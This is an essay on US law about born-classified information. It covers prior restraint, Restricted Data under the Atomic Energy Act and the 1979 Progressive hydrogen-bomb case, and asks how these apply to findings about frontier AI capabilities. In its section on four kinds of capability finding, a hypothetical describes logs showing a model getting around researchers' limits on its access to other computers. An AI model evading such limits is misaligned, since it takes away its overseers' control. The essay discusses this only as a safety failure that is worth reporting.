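# Born-classified information and the publication of frontier AI capability findings

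## Classification at creation and the rule against prior restraint

In United States law, information is "born classified" if it is secret from the moment someone creates it, regardless of who that is or whether an official has seen it. The doctrine developed around nuclear weapons. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now make findings that a government might also want to keep secret, and it could use a similar rule to do so.

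If a laboratory's unreleased model works out how to break a widely used encryption method, the researchers who read its output know something that could do great damage in the wrong hands. Can they describe it to a colleague at a university or post a paper, or is the finding already secret before they have told the government it exists? A similar case arose in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause that line of work, but it was unclear whether all of them did.

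Two bodies of law affect the researchers. Classification rules determine which information is secret. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, limits what the government may do to people who want to publish.

### Secrecy by decision

Most official secrets in the United States begin with original classification, in which an authorised official decides that a particular piece of government information needs protection. President Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), whose text the Information Security Oversight Office publishes.

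Original classification requires four conditions. The person classifying must have original classification authority, which belongs to the President, the Vice President, designated agency heads and officials, and those to whom they have delegated it in writing. The information must be produced by or for the government, or the government must own or control it. It must fall within one of eight listed categories. The official must determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

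An AI finding could easily fit the order's categories, which include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory's discovery falls outside the system because it doesn't meet the condition about ownership and control. The laboratory's own staff found the flaw, using its money, its machines and a model it had trained. The order therefore gives officials no power to classify the discovery, however much it alarms them.

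That changes once the government is involved in the work. If a company tests a model under contract for a defence agency, it is producing information for the government, and an official may classify the results. The same applies to tests that agencies run themselves. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes an executive order directing agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Scores from such a process can be classified in the ordinary way. The position is less clear when a company makes a discovery by itself and then reports it to an agency. The agency can classify its own analysis of the report, but it is hard to see how the classification order would cover the copy the company already held.

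Under the order, officials may not classify basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This gives AI research only limited protection, because some basic research does clearly relate to national security, such as a mathematical proof that a common encryption method is weak. Private research stays outside the classification system mainly because it is privately owned, and only secondarily because it is research.

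The ordinary system comes close to secrecy at creation in one case. When an agency's employee, contractor, licensee or grantee who has no authority to classify produces something they believe needs classifying, they must protect it as if it were already classified and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This secrecy is provisional, depends on the originator's belief, and covers only people who already have one of those relationships with an agency. A future licensing scheme for frontier models might make their developers "licensees", but the condition about government ownership or control would still be an obstacle to a final decision to classify.

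Several other provisions favour openness. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must not classify it, though nobody can enforce this rule in court. Classification must have an end date, with 25 years as the usual maximum. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, to spare an organisation embarrassment or to restrain competition. People with authorised access may challenge a classification they think is improper.

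### Secrecy without a decision

Wikipedia's *Born secret* gives the usual definition of born-classified information as information that is automatically classified from the moment of its creation, regardless of author or location. Legislators describe a subject in advance, and whatever anyone later works out within that subject is secret without an official having to classify it. Officials decide only what to release. The standard example is Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act.

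Under the executive order, the laboratory's researchers are free to discuss their findings unless someone with authority classifies them, and on these facts nobody has that authority. Under a born-classified rule covering weaknesses in encryption, the output would be classified as soon as it appeared on the screen, possibly before any of the researchers understood it. A researcher unsure whether the statute covered a result could break the law by showing it to the only colleague able to tell. Wikipedia notes that scholars call the doctrine unique in American law because it can make it a crime to discuss information that is already public.

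The two systems operate in parallel, and the born-classified category prevails where they overlap. *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), a section of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Energy to check documents containing national security information for Restricted Data before releasing them. The Secretary may not allow automatic declassification under the executive order where it could disclose Restricted Data.

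Ordinary classification mostly binds people who have agreed to it. Government employees and contractors sign agreements, and the courts enforce them. *Classified Documents*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, summarises *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court held a former CIA officer to his agreement to submit his writing to the agency before publication. He had not done so, and argued that his book contained nothing classified. The researchers in the laboratory have signed no such agreement with the government. A rule that bound them anyway would rest only on the government's power to restrict speech, which the courts have kept narrow.

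### Stopping publication and punishing it

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Subsequent punishment comes after publication, when the state prosecutes the speaker or a court awards damages. American courts are much less willing to allow prior restraint than subsequent punishment, even when the words are the same.

Part of the reason is historical. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court traced it to the English struggle against press licensing and quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that press freedom meant people could publish without permission but then had to answer for what they published. There are also practical reasons. A prosecutor who acts after publication must prove a case about words that everyone can read, whereas a censor keeps the words from everyone, including people who might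 have shown that the censor was wrong, and the speaker must stay silent during the litigation. The Court also cited critics of Blackstone's view, who argued that freedom from censors is worth little if the state may jail people afterwards for harmless publications. Later punishment therefore has constitutional limits too, but the government can justify it more easily than prior restraint.

*Near* concerned a 1925 Minnesota statute that let officials sue to suppress a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In the autumn of 1927 *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper, published nine issues devoted largely to charges that a gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging and that city officials were failing to act. It accused the police chief of taking part in graft. A state court permanently forbade the defendants to publish any such paper again, and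 disobeying the order was punishable by up to a year in jail. Publishers could defend themselves under the statute by proving that their charges were true and were made with good motives and for justifiable ends.

The Supreme Court struck the statute down as applied to charges of official misconduct. Chief Justice Hughes called the procedure "of the essence of censorship" and wrote that officials who felt wronged could sue for libel. He argued that if a legislature could make publishers justify themselves to a judge before publishing, it could just as well make them do so before an administrative officer, which would be only a step from a complete system of censorship. This argument bears on any scheme for clearing research with an agency.

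Hughes also allowed for exceptions. A government at war might prevent the obstruction of recruiting, or stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of soldiers. He mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence too. None of this was at issue in *Near*, so the list was not part of the holding, but later judges have built on it. An enemy who reads a sailing date can use it immediately, without working anything else out, and the ship cannot be called back in time. Much of the later argument is about how closely other kinds of information resemble a sailing date.

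### The Pentagon Papers

The leading case on prior restraint and national security is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The Supreme Court heard argument on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers four days later. In an unsigned opinion of three short paragraphs, it held that there is a heavy presumption against the constitutionality of any prior restraint, that the government carries a heavy burden of justifying one, and that the government had not met that burden.

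The Court did not settle what would have been enough to justify an injunction. Six justices voted for the newspapers, three dissented, and all nine wrote separately. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no restraint on the press. Thurgood Marshall, as MTSU summarises his opinion, objected that Congress had passed no law authorising such injunctions and that courts could not make one up. William Brennan and Potter Stewart said what harm the government would have to prove.

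Brennan's version is narrower. The government must allege and prove that publication will "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could" or "might" or "may" do harm, and he would have refused even a temporary order on that basis. He was willing to assume that the power of modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Eight years later, in the *Progressive* case of 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

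Stewart, joined by Byron White, believed that the executive was right to want some of the documents kept secret. He still voted against the injunction, because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Lawyers commonly treat that standard as the working test, though only two justices signed the opinion.

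These tests are much harder to meet than the executive order's standard for classification. An official may classify a document if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause some damage that the official can describe, but to stop an outsider from publishing it, the government must show that severe damage is practically certain and imminent. The government had proposed an intermediate test, a "grave and irreparable" danger, which White declined to adopt without guidance from Congress. He was also concerned that, because the disputed material stays sealed in such cases and the opinions cannot discuss it, a ruling for the government would have given other courts little idea of where the line was.

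White left two options open to a future government. He found the burden unmet "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", which suggests that a carefully drawn statute might fare better. How much better is uncertain, because the Court in *Near* had struck down a restraint that a legislature had expressly authorised. He also wrote that the government could still prosecute the newspapers after losing an injunction, and pointed to section 798 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to publish classified information about the cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government. Because that section covers only classified information, it would apparently not apply to researchers who found a flaw independently and published it, unless some other law had made their finding secret from the moment it existed.

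### Content-based restrictions and strict scrutiny

First Amendment protection also depends on whether a restriction is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on publishing ways to break encryption is content-based, whereas a city's ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is not. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based restrictions, upholding them only if they serve a compelling interest and are narrowly tailored to it. In practice, the government must show that the rule covers little more speech than it needs to and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Judges readily accept national security as a compelling interest, so the argument in such cases is usually about tailoring.

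A law that made AI findings on certain subjects secret until an agency released them would face both the doctrine on content-based laws, because it would restrict findings by subject, and the rule against prior restraint, because it would apply before publication. A law that only punished publication afterwards would avoid the rule against prior restraint, but a court would generally still apply strict scrutiny.

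### Four kinds of capability finding

Tailoring depends on what a rule covers, and "capability finding" is a broad term. It means a result showing what an AI model can do, or something dangerous that a model itself discovered. One experiment can produce four different kinds of information. Suppose the laboratory's researchers give their model 40 code-breaking problems and it solves 31. The first kind is the test score, 31 out of 40. The second is the method, which is the combination of instructions, software tools, extra training and computing time that the researchers used to get that score. The third is a dangerous discovery, since one of the solutions reveals a real flaw in a cipher that banks use. The fourth is evidence of a safety failure, since the logs show that the model got around the researchers' limits on its access to other computers.

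A test score shows that a model can do something and roughly how reliably. It gives an attacker no instructions, though it may show a rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence service where effort would be productive. Any harm depends on a long series of decisions by other people, so it is hard to call direct or immediate in Stewart's sense. Customers and regulators have few other ways to judge a model they have not used.

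How dangerous a method is depends on who has a model good enough to use it on. If only one laboratory does, outsiders can do little with a published method until a comparable model appears whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download. They could then use the paper as working instructions. An agency deciding whether to release a method would therefore have to guess at the state of the field months or years ahead.

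Once a dangerous discovery is written down, using it no longer requires the model. Of everything the experiment produced, the flaw in the banks' cipher is most like the sailing date of a troopship. The comparison is imperfect, since an attack may take long engineering work and defenders may replace the cipher first. Other people can also make the same discovery without a leak, because it is a fact about the world. Anthropic made this point about the 2026 weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A developer can also announce that a discovery exists without publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that there were weaknesses but restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

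Evidence of a safety failure shows that a model behaved in a way its developers did not intend or could not control. Often it contains nothing an attacker could use. Other laboratories need it to look for the same fault in their own models, and the public can use it to judge how well a company manages what it builds. Suppressing it would most closely resemble what the Court condemned in *Near*, although *Near* involved criticism of public officials and these reports would usually criticise a private company. The executive order's bar on classifying information to prevent embarrassment would not apply to a born-classified rule unless Congress included it. Such reports cannot always be separated from the more dangerous material, because a full account of how the model got past the researchers' limits also describes a method for getting past them.

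## Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

Congress created Restricted Data, the only kind of information it has made born classified, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced that law and remains in force, kept the category almost unchanged. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the system until 1975, and the Department of Energy now decides what to release.

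### What the definition covers

Section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material; or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which fuel both bombs and reactors. The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category, but it makes no exception for privately produced or already published data.

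These subjects are broader than they look. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 House Committee on Government Operations report on secrecy in patents, cryptography and nuclear research, reprints an article in which the law professor Mary Cheh examined the definition's terms. The "design" of a weapon includes research and development data, and research and development includes theoretical analysis. The word "concerning" broadens the definition further. Cheh thought it could conceivably cover a discussion in a college physics class or daily news reports of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island.

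Enrico Fermi, who had worked on the bomb, told a congressional committee in 1949 how secrecy affected his teaching. He wanted to give his nuclear physics students in Chicago some background on atomic energy. He had a fair idea of what was secret, but he avoided the subject because a student might ask something he could not answer in an open classroom.

### How the Act treats a private discovery

If an engineer who has never worked for the government designs a better gas centrifuge at home, the design is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out uranium-235, which can be used in bombs, so the design concerns the production of special nuclear material. An official who examines the design later only determines whether it met the definition from the start.

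Inside the nuclear programme, only people the government has investigated and cleared may access Restricted Data. The engineer has no clearance, and Cheh left open whether such a person would need one to keep their own work. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, thought the situation could arise. Department of Energy witnesses told the House committee in 1980 that no statute prohibits mere possession. The committee concluded that the government could not punish private citizens for having Restricted Data or make them submit it for clearance.

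The Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the Department of Energy within about six months or apply for a patent. The Patent Office must show the Department any such application, so officials will learn of an engineer's new uranium centrifuge either way. A journalist who writes about how an existing bomb works has probably invented nothing and has nothing to report.

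Restricted Data stays secret until an official declassifies it. Under section 2162, the Department of Energy may declassify data that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and it must continuously review all Restricted Data. If the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to declassify it, and the President settles disputes. The two departments can also move such data into the ordinary system for defence secrets. By 1980, only officials at or above the rank of assistant secretary could make the original decision to declassify a subject, but junior staff could then apply that decision to individual documents.

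Restricted Data has no expiry date. A 1954 House bill would have ended the secrecy of each item after three years unless officials specifically found that it should continue, but Congress left that clause out of the final Act.

### What each offence requires

Section 2274 applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or unlawfully. The most serious offence is communicating it with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, according to the statute's text on govinfo.

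A scientist or journalist has more to fear from the section's other offence, which requires no bad intent. A person commits it by communicating the data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data* gives the maximum penalty as ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both. Neither offence, as worded, requires the speaker to know that the information is Restricted Data.

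When Cheh wrote, no court had interpreted "reason to believe" in this Act, but the Supreme Court had read similar words in the Espionage Act broadly. It held in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) that information can give a foreign nation an advantage without harming the United States. Cheh argued that, on that reading, a scientist could be guilty for publishing a discovery to help the United States while aware that it would also help other countries. Representative Paul McCloskey, a former prosecutor who took part in the committee's inquiry, doubted that the government could convict such a scientist, since twelve jurors would have to agree beyond reasonable doubt. He reported that the Justice Department and the FBI also had little hope of a conviction. Both may be right, because a broadly worded offence can still be very hard to prove.

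Section 2277 applies to present and former government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees, according to govinfo's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*. They commit an offence if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data, even if they foresee no harm. The maximum fine is $12,500, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2277*.

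Neither section seems to cover the engineer, who was never an insider and has no reason to expect that anyone would misuse the design. The engineer could apparently show it to a friend without committing either crime, even though the design is Restricted Data the whole time.

Section 2280 allows the government to act before publication. If the agency judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction. The court may grant one if the agency shows that its judgment is correct. The government does not have to persuade a jury or prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The section contains nothing like Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, so a judge who wanted to apply that test would have to take it from the First Amendment. The government relied on Section 2280 in the *Progressive* case of 1979.

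### From the laboratory to the statute

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government asked them to. From February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, urged colleagues to withhold results on uranium fission in case Germany used them. As Quist recounts, the first attempts failed, partly because the Americans had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot's group in France. By June 1940 a committee under Gregory Breit was reviewing papers on fission before publication. Papers it held back would eventually appear with their original dates, so that their authors kept the credit for being first.

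This voluntary system may have done a lot of good. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But in early 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped appearing in the journals. He inferred that the United States had made the work secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build an atomic bomb.

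The Army's Manhattan Project then took secrecy much further. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, wrote a study of the born-classified idea for the House committee, which printed it with its report. He wrote that everything about the project, including its existence, was in effect born classified. When the war ended, officials held hundreds of thousands of secret documents and had no settled rules for releasing them.

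Senator Brien McMahon's first bill for peacetime control of atomic energy, introduced in December 1945, promised the "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and would have allowed restrictions only on related technical information. Over the next four months, McMahon's committee moved towards tighter control. News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada alarmed its members, who also found the distinction between scientific and technical information unworkable. They renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and replaced the distinction with the category of Restricted Data. The definition kept all the information it covered secret, as it had been during the war, until officials decided otherwise.

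### Whether Congress meant to bind private people

The phrase "all data" is unqualified, and the AEC always read it as covering private work. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark gave this reading some support, telling the Commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. Clark admitted that laymen might doubt this and suggested that Congress could settle it by adding the words "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed the letter to the responsible congressional committee, which took no action.

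The question hardly mattered for years. The 1946 Act gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made it, so almost everyone who produced Restricted Data worked under a government contract. After 1954, companies had to accept the Commission's security rules to get access to its reactor data. Hewlett found that the Commission kept all the Restricted Data of the 1950s under its control through these arrangements.

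That changed in 1960, when several American companies asked to work on gas centrifuges. Centrifuge plants might be small, cheap and easy to hide, and a company could develop the machines without asking for government data. In 1961 the Commission amended its access rules to cover centrifuge work even by companies that wanted no access. From 1963 its staff drafted a separate regulation, Part 26, that would require a permit to share privately generated Restricted Data.

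In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, argued that the Act did not give the Atomic Energy Commission control over private information. Such control would have been a drastic step, he said, and Congress would surely have mentioned it. He read the passage on controlling Restricted Data as a statement of policy that gave the Commission no power. He also argued that the clearance rules, by referring to contractors and licensees, implied that the Commission had no control over anyone else, and that its power to make regulations protecting Restricted Data covered only data that people had received through activities authorised under the Act. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded that these points had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1945 and 1946, when protecting the secret of the bomb came before everything else.

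The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal penalties. When the Commission published it in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights and thought the regulation violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The association argued that Congress had never clearly faced the question, because important private research began only after 1954.

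That last argument is slightly overstated, because Congress had some warning. In 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop people from communicating militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered, and in 1947 Congress had Clark's letter. Congress still re-enacted the definition in 1954 without limiting it. However, neither side could point to a passage in which Congress discussed whether a private citizen's own ideas should be secret. The Commission's reading is closer to the wording of the definition, but Barrett's is more consistent with the rest of the Act.

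Parks and other lawyers at the Commission tried to save Part 26 by defining the controlled information more precisely. This answered the complaint that the rule was vague, but colleagues objected that precise definitions left loopholes through which Restricted Data could reach the public. The commissioners looked at another draft in January 1969 and were still unconvinced. They sent it out for more legal advice and never issued it.

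### How the rule worked on private researchers

Without a regulation, the Commission relied on requests and contracts. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked four companies to stop their private centrifuge research, and all four did. Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the Commission while exploring whether short, powerful laser pulses could heat small pellets of fuel until the atoms fused. KMS was seeking controlled fusion, but the physics might also help in designing hydrogen bombs, so a private company was again producing Restricted Data.

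The Commission responded with contracts that involved no money, in which companies agreed to secrecy controls. Its General Counsel had opposed this in 1967, calling it "very unorthodox" to make private people sign contracts and arguing that a government should direct people by rules and orders instead of bargaining with them. But a company that signed was bound by its own promise, and the Commission did not have to defend its reading of the Act in court.

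The rule could burden inventors, as it did Keith Brueckner of KMS Fusion, who applied in July 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled fusion. The application counted as Restricted Data, and that October the government imposed a secrecy order barring him from disclosing its contents. The government lifted the order four years later. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the invention useful only in an atomic weapon. Brueckner appealed with the Department of Energy's support, and a court overruled the Patent Office in June 1980, almost ten years after he filed.

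In 1998 the Department of Energy issued its first published regulations on classifying and declassifying Restricted Data (10 CFR part 1045). Under the 1998 text, privately generated information becomes classified as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides so in writing, and neither may delegate the decision. The Secretary made the first such decision on 26 June 2001, classifying some information about SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes.

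This rule is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which the SILEX information was either Restricted Data from the start or never Restricted Data at all. Quist makes a similar complaint about another part of the regulations, which refers to officials "classifying" information that the Act classifies automatically. In practice, though, the rule substantially protects people who never agreed to keep secrets, because it restores the need for an official decision in their case and assigns that decision to the two most senior people in the Department.

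The government has seldom taken private people to court over Restricted Data. Until 1979 the only reported cases under section 2274 concerned espionage. Quist counts only one suit against a private party who refused to comply, the 1979 case over the hydrogen-bomb article, but the House report records a second that year, in which the government obtained a temporary order against a student newspaper in Berkeley. People usually complied, as *Scientific American* did in 1950 when the AEC objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

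Court cases are a poor measure of how often officials used the rule, because much of its use was in the patent system. In 1979 the Department of Energy sponsored the renewal of 1,117 secrecy orders. Most covered the government's own inventions, but 76 were on privately owned applications, all of which contained Restricted Data. Orders on private applications lasted eleven years on average.

### What the House committee found in 1980

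In part III of its report, the committee gave a factual account of Restricted Data and promised findings later. It held off because the Energy and Justice Departments had refused to answer questions about the hydrogen-bomb case while it was in court, and because the documents released in the settlement had not arrived by the committee's deadline.

The hearings still revealed much about how officials used the Act. McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, the Department of Energy's deputy general counsel, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases," Fygi answered, but he denied that frightening scientists was a deliberate policy. In April 1979 four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government itself had released classified information during the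 case. The Department classified their letter, then declassified it almost a year later, the day before the committee's hearing.

The Department told the committee that the born-classified concept was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war, and it opposed any major change to the Act. McCloskey introduced a bill to exclude lawfully published information, and anything derived from it, from the definition of Restricted Data. The bill would also have required proof that a private citizen specifically intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The committee warned that if the Justice Department chose not to prosecute, the Act might become "virtually unenforceable".

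### Criticism and release

Lawyers objected to the definition almost at once. James Newman, writing in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1947, called it "sweepingly inclusive in scope". Harold Green, a former AEC lawyer, wrote in 1956 that it covered virtually all the atomic information the Commission thought worth protecting. In 1973 Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt, in the *Columbia Law Review*, found nothing in the Act's history to show whether Congress had meant the ban on communicating Restricted Data to cover publication.

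Engineers and industry had a more practical complaint. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the AEC's declassification division knew for certain what was still secret, so outsiders dared to publish only what they knew to be out of date. Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York bar had proposed in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or another category Congress had named, or the Commission found a positive reason to withhold it. A panel advising Congress recommended in 1956 that only weapons information should be born classified. The AEC replied that this would hand decisions about sensitive reactor work to the military, and pointed out that once it had released a whole subject, new work on that subject was no longer born classified.

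Because of that second point, the AEC could shrink the category without a change in the law. The process began with the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project, published by the government in August 1945. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, the report followed written criteria for what could be released. One ground for releasing a fact was that fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

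That November a committee of seven scientists under the physicist Richard Tolman drew up a general policy. Its members doubted that hiding scientific information could help national security in the long term. They accepted that secrecy might be worthwhile if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would leave the country disastrously weak in twenty years. The senior scientists who reviewed documents under this policy wrote in 1946 that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

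Reviewing documents one at a time was slow. The Manhattan Project had declassified about 500 by the end of 1946, and in 1947 some 120 scientists and engineers recommended releasing just over 1,000 more. Releasing whole subjects was much faster. In August 1948 the AEC declassified all instrumentation and mathematics, and all research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or the elements above atomic number 90. The 1954 Act relaxed the test for release. Under the 1946 Act, officials had to find that publication would not adversely affect the nation's security, which was difficult when almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The new test of "undue risk" let them weigh that help against the benefits of release, and extensive declassification followed between 1955 and 1978.

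Cheh thought officials still released too little. A classification officer can later correct a mistaken decision to keep something secret, but can't undo a mistaken release. Under a born-classified rule, information also stays secret unless someone acts to release it. The Department would release a field of research only if the chance that it would produce classified results was "essentially zero". The only available list of released subjects was more than six years old, and the Department called it obsolete.

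The government also erred by releasing some information that helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's 1974 nuclear test increased concern about these releases, but the Department of Energy believed it could not reclassify what it had released. In 1981 Congress gave the Department a separate power to restrict some unclassified information, including declassified details of weapon design, though the Department's regulations limit that power to government information.

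### Why the category was workable

The definition was broad but tied to a physical subject. Someone designing a centrifuge or a reactor core would know that the work concerned nuclear material, even if they could not tell which parts were still secret. The 1998 regulations made this easier to judge by listing fourteen areas that the Department presumes to be unclassified and six that it presumes to be classified.

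The AEC also had a permanent staff to administer the category, including classification officers at its main sites and scientists who reviewed documents in their own fields. It kept written guides and revised them as knowledge spread. A rule that makes information secret from the moment it is created depends on such a staff, because nothing it covers becomes public until one of them clears it for release.

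The government's control of materials probably mattered most. A person who knew how a bomb worked still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on this need by setting up inspections of nuclear material, and the House committee saw the treaty as, in effect, an admission that the know-how was already public. Inside the United States, the government's monopoly on these materials also meant that for years almost anyone doing serious nuclear work had signed a government contract. These contracts bound them to secrecy whether or not the born-classified rule applied to private citizens. The serious disputes began when companies took up centrifuges and lasers, which they could develop without the Commission's data or contracts.

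## The Progressive case of 1979

In March 1979 the government asked a court, for the first time, to apply the born-classified rule to a publisher. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, wanted to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author was Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force captain who had taken only a few undergraduate courses in science.

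### How Morland assembled the article

In a talk on the case, Morland (2005) recalled that he had started out wanting a model bomb to open in front of the environmental activists he was lecturing to in 1978, so he needed to know what was inside a real one. He asked an audience at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where one of the bomb factories stood, gave him a rough and partly correct answer.

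He also read encyclopedias. Edward Teller, one of the two inventors of the American design, had written the entry in the *Encyclopedia Americana*, and its drawing was basically right. Other encyclopedias printed different drawings, so Morland had to work out which parts to believe. *The Progressive* then gave him an assignment and $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories. He interviewed physicists and noted what they corrected. At Los Alamos, a veteran of the wartime bomb project looked at Teller's drawing and mentioned a missing part, and Morland worked out the rest from that remark.

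Morland published for political reasons. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, he called nuclear bomb secrets a hoax and argued that disarmament depended on the public understanding the weapons (Morland, 1999). He and his editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, were also willing to provoke a test case on the Atomic Energy Act.

In February 1979 Day sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, who later helped the defence and wrote a book about the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). In it they recalled finding serious technical errors, no measurements, and a couple of concepts that were new to them but that any competent physicist would probably deduce. A country starting from the article would still have needed a multibillion-dollar programme. They thought Morland could have made his point about secrecy with much less detail.

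### The demand for cuts and the restraining order

Another draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT who had for years challenged his graduate students to work out the secret. He urged the magazine not to print the article, and when the editors refused, he gave his copy to the Department of Energy. The magazine then delivered its own copy on 27 February and asked the Department to check the article's accuracy.

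The judge's findings of fact in Warren (1979), *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, record what followed. On 1 March the Department's general counsel telephoned the editors, told them the article contained Restricted Data and asked them not to publish it. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary for defence programmes, offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The government wanted to remove about a fifth of the text. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless a court promptly stopped it, and the government sued the following day.

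A judge in Madison disqualified himself, and the case passed to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren heard lawyers for both sides and issued a temporary restraining order. According to Morland, he had not read the article. Warren said in court that he would want to think hard before he gave "the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda. He found no substantial harm to the magazine in a "mere delay".

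### The born-classified argument in court

The government's lawyers accepted that some of the data might be Morland's "original work product" rather than leaked, but argued that it was classified either way. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) quoted their explanation that Congress had thought secrecy at birth necessary so that nobody would divulge sensitive information before officials could assess it. A later brief called the idea "not so surprising", because Congress in 1946 was also making the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. The lawyers added that Congress had not interfered with the Atomic Energy Commission's reading of the Act since then.

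The government also argued that it could classify even public facts once someone had drawn them together, if the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country.

James Goodale, a lawyer and executive at the New York Times Company, answered that every invention is a combination of facts in the public domain, so the government's theory would immediately make any atomic invention government property. The government could have used the same argument against a Princeton student's well-publicised thesis on how to make an atomic bomb. Goodale also doubted that the Act covered publication, since it forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data and does not mention publishing it. In the Pentagon Papers litigation, a trial judge had held that similar wording in the Espionage Act did not cover publication, and Justice Douglas had agreed.

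### The defence

The defendants argued that the government had to meet the Pentagon Papers test whatever the Act allowed, and that the Act was unconstitutionally vague and overbroad if Congress had meant it to authorise prior restraint more broadly. They also argued that the information was already public. They quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had held in an earlier espionage case that someone who only condenses and rearranges public information does not give a foreign government the "advantage" the law was concerned with.

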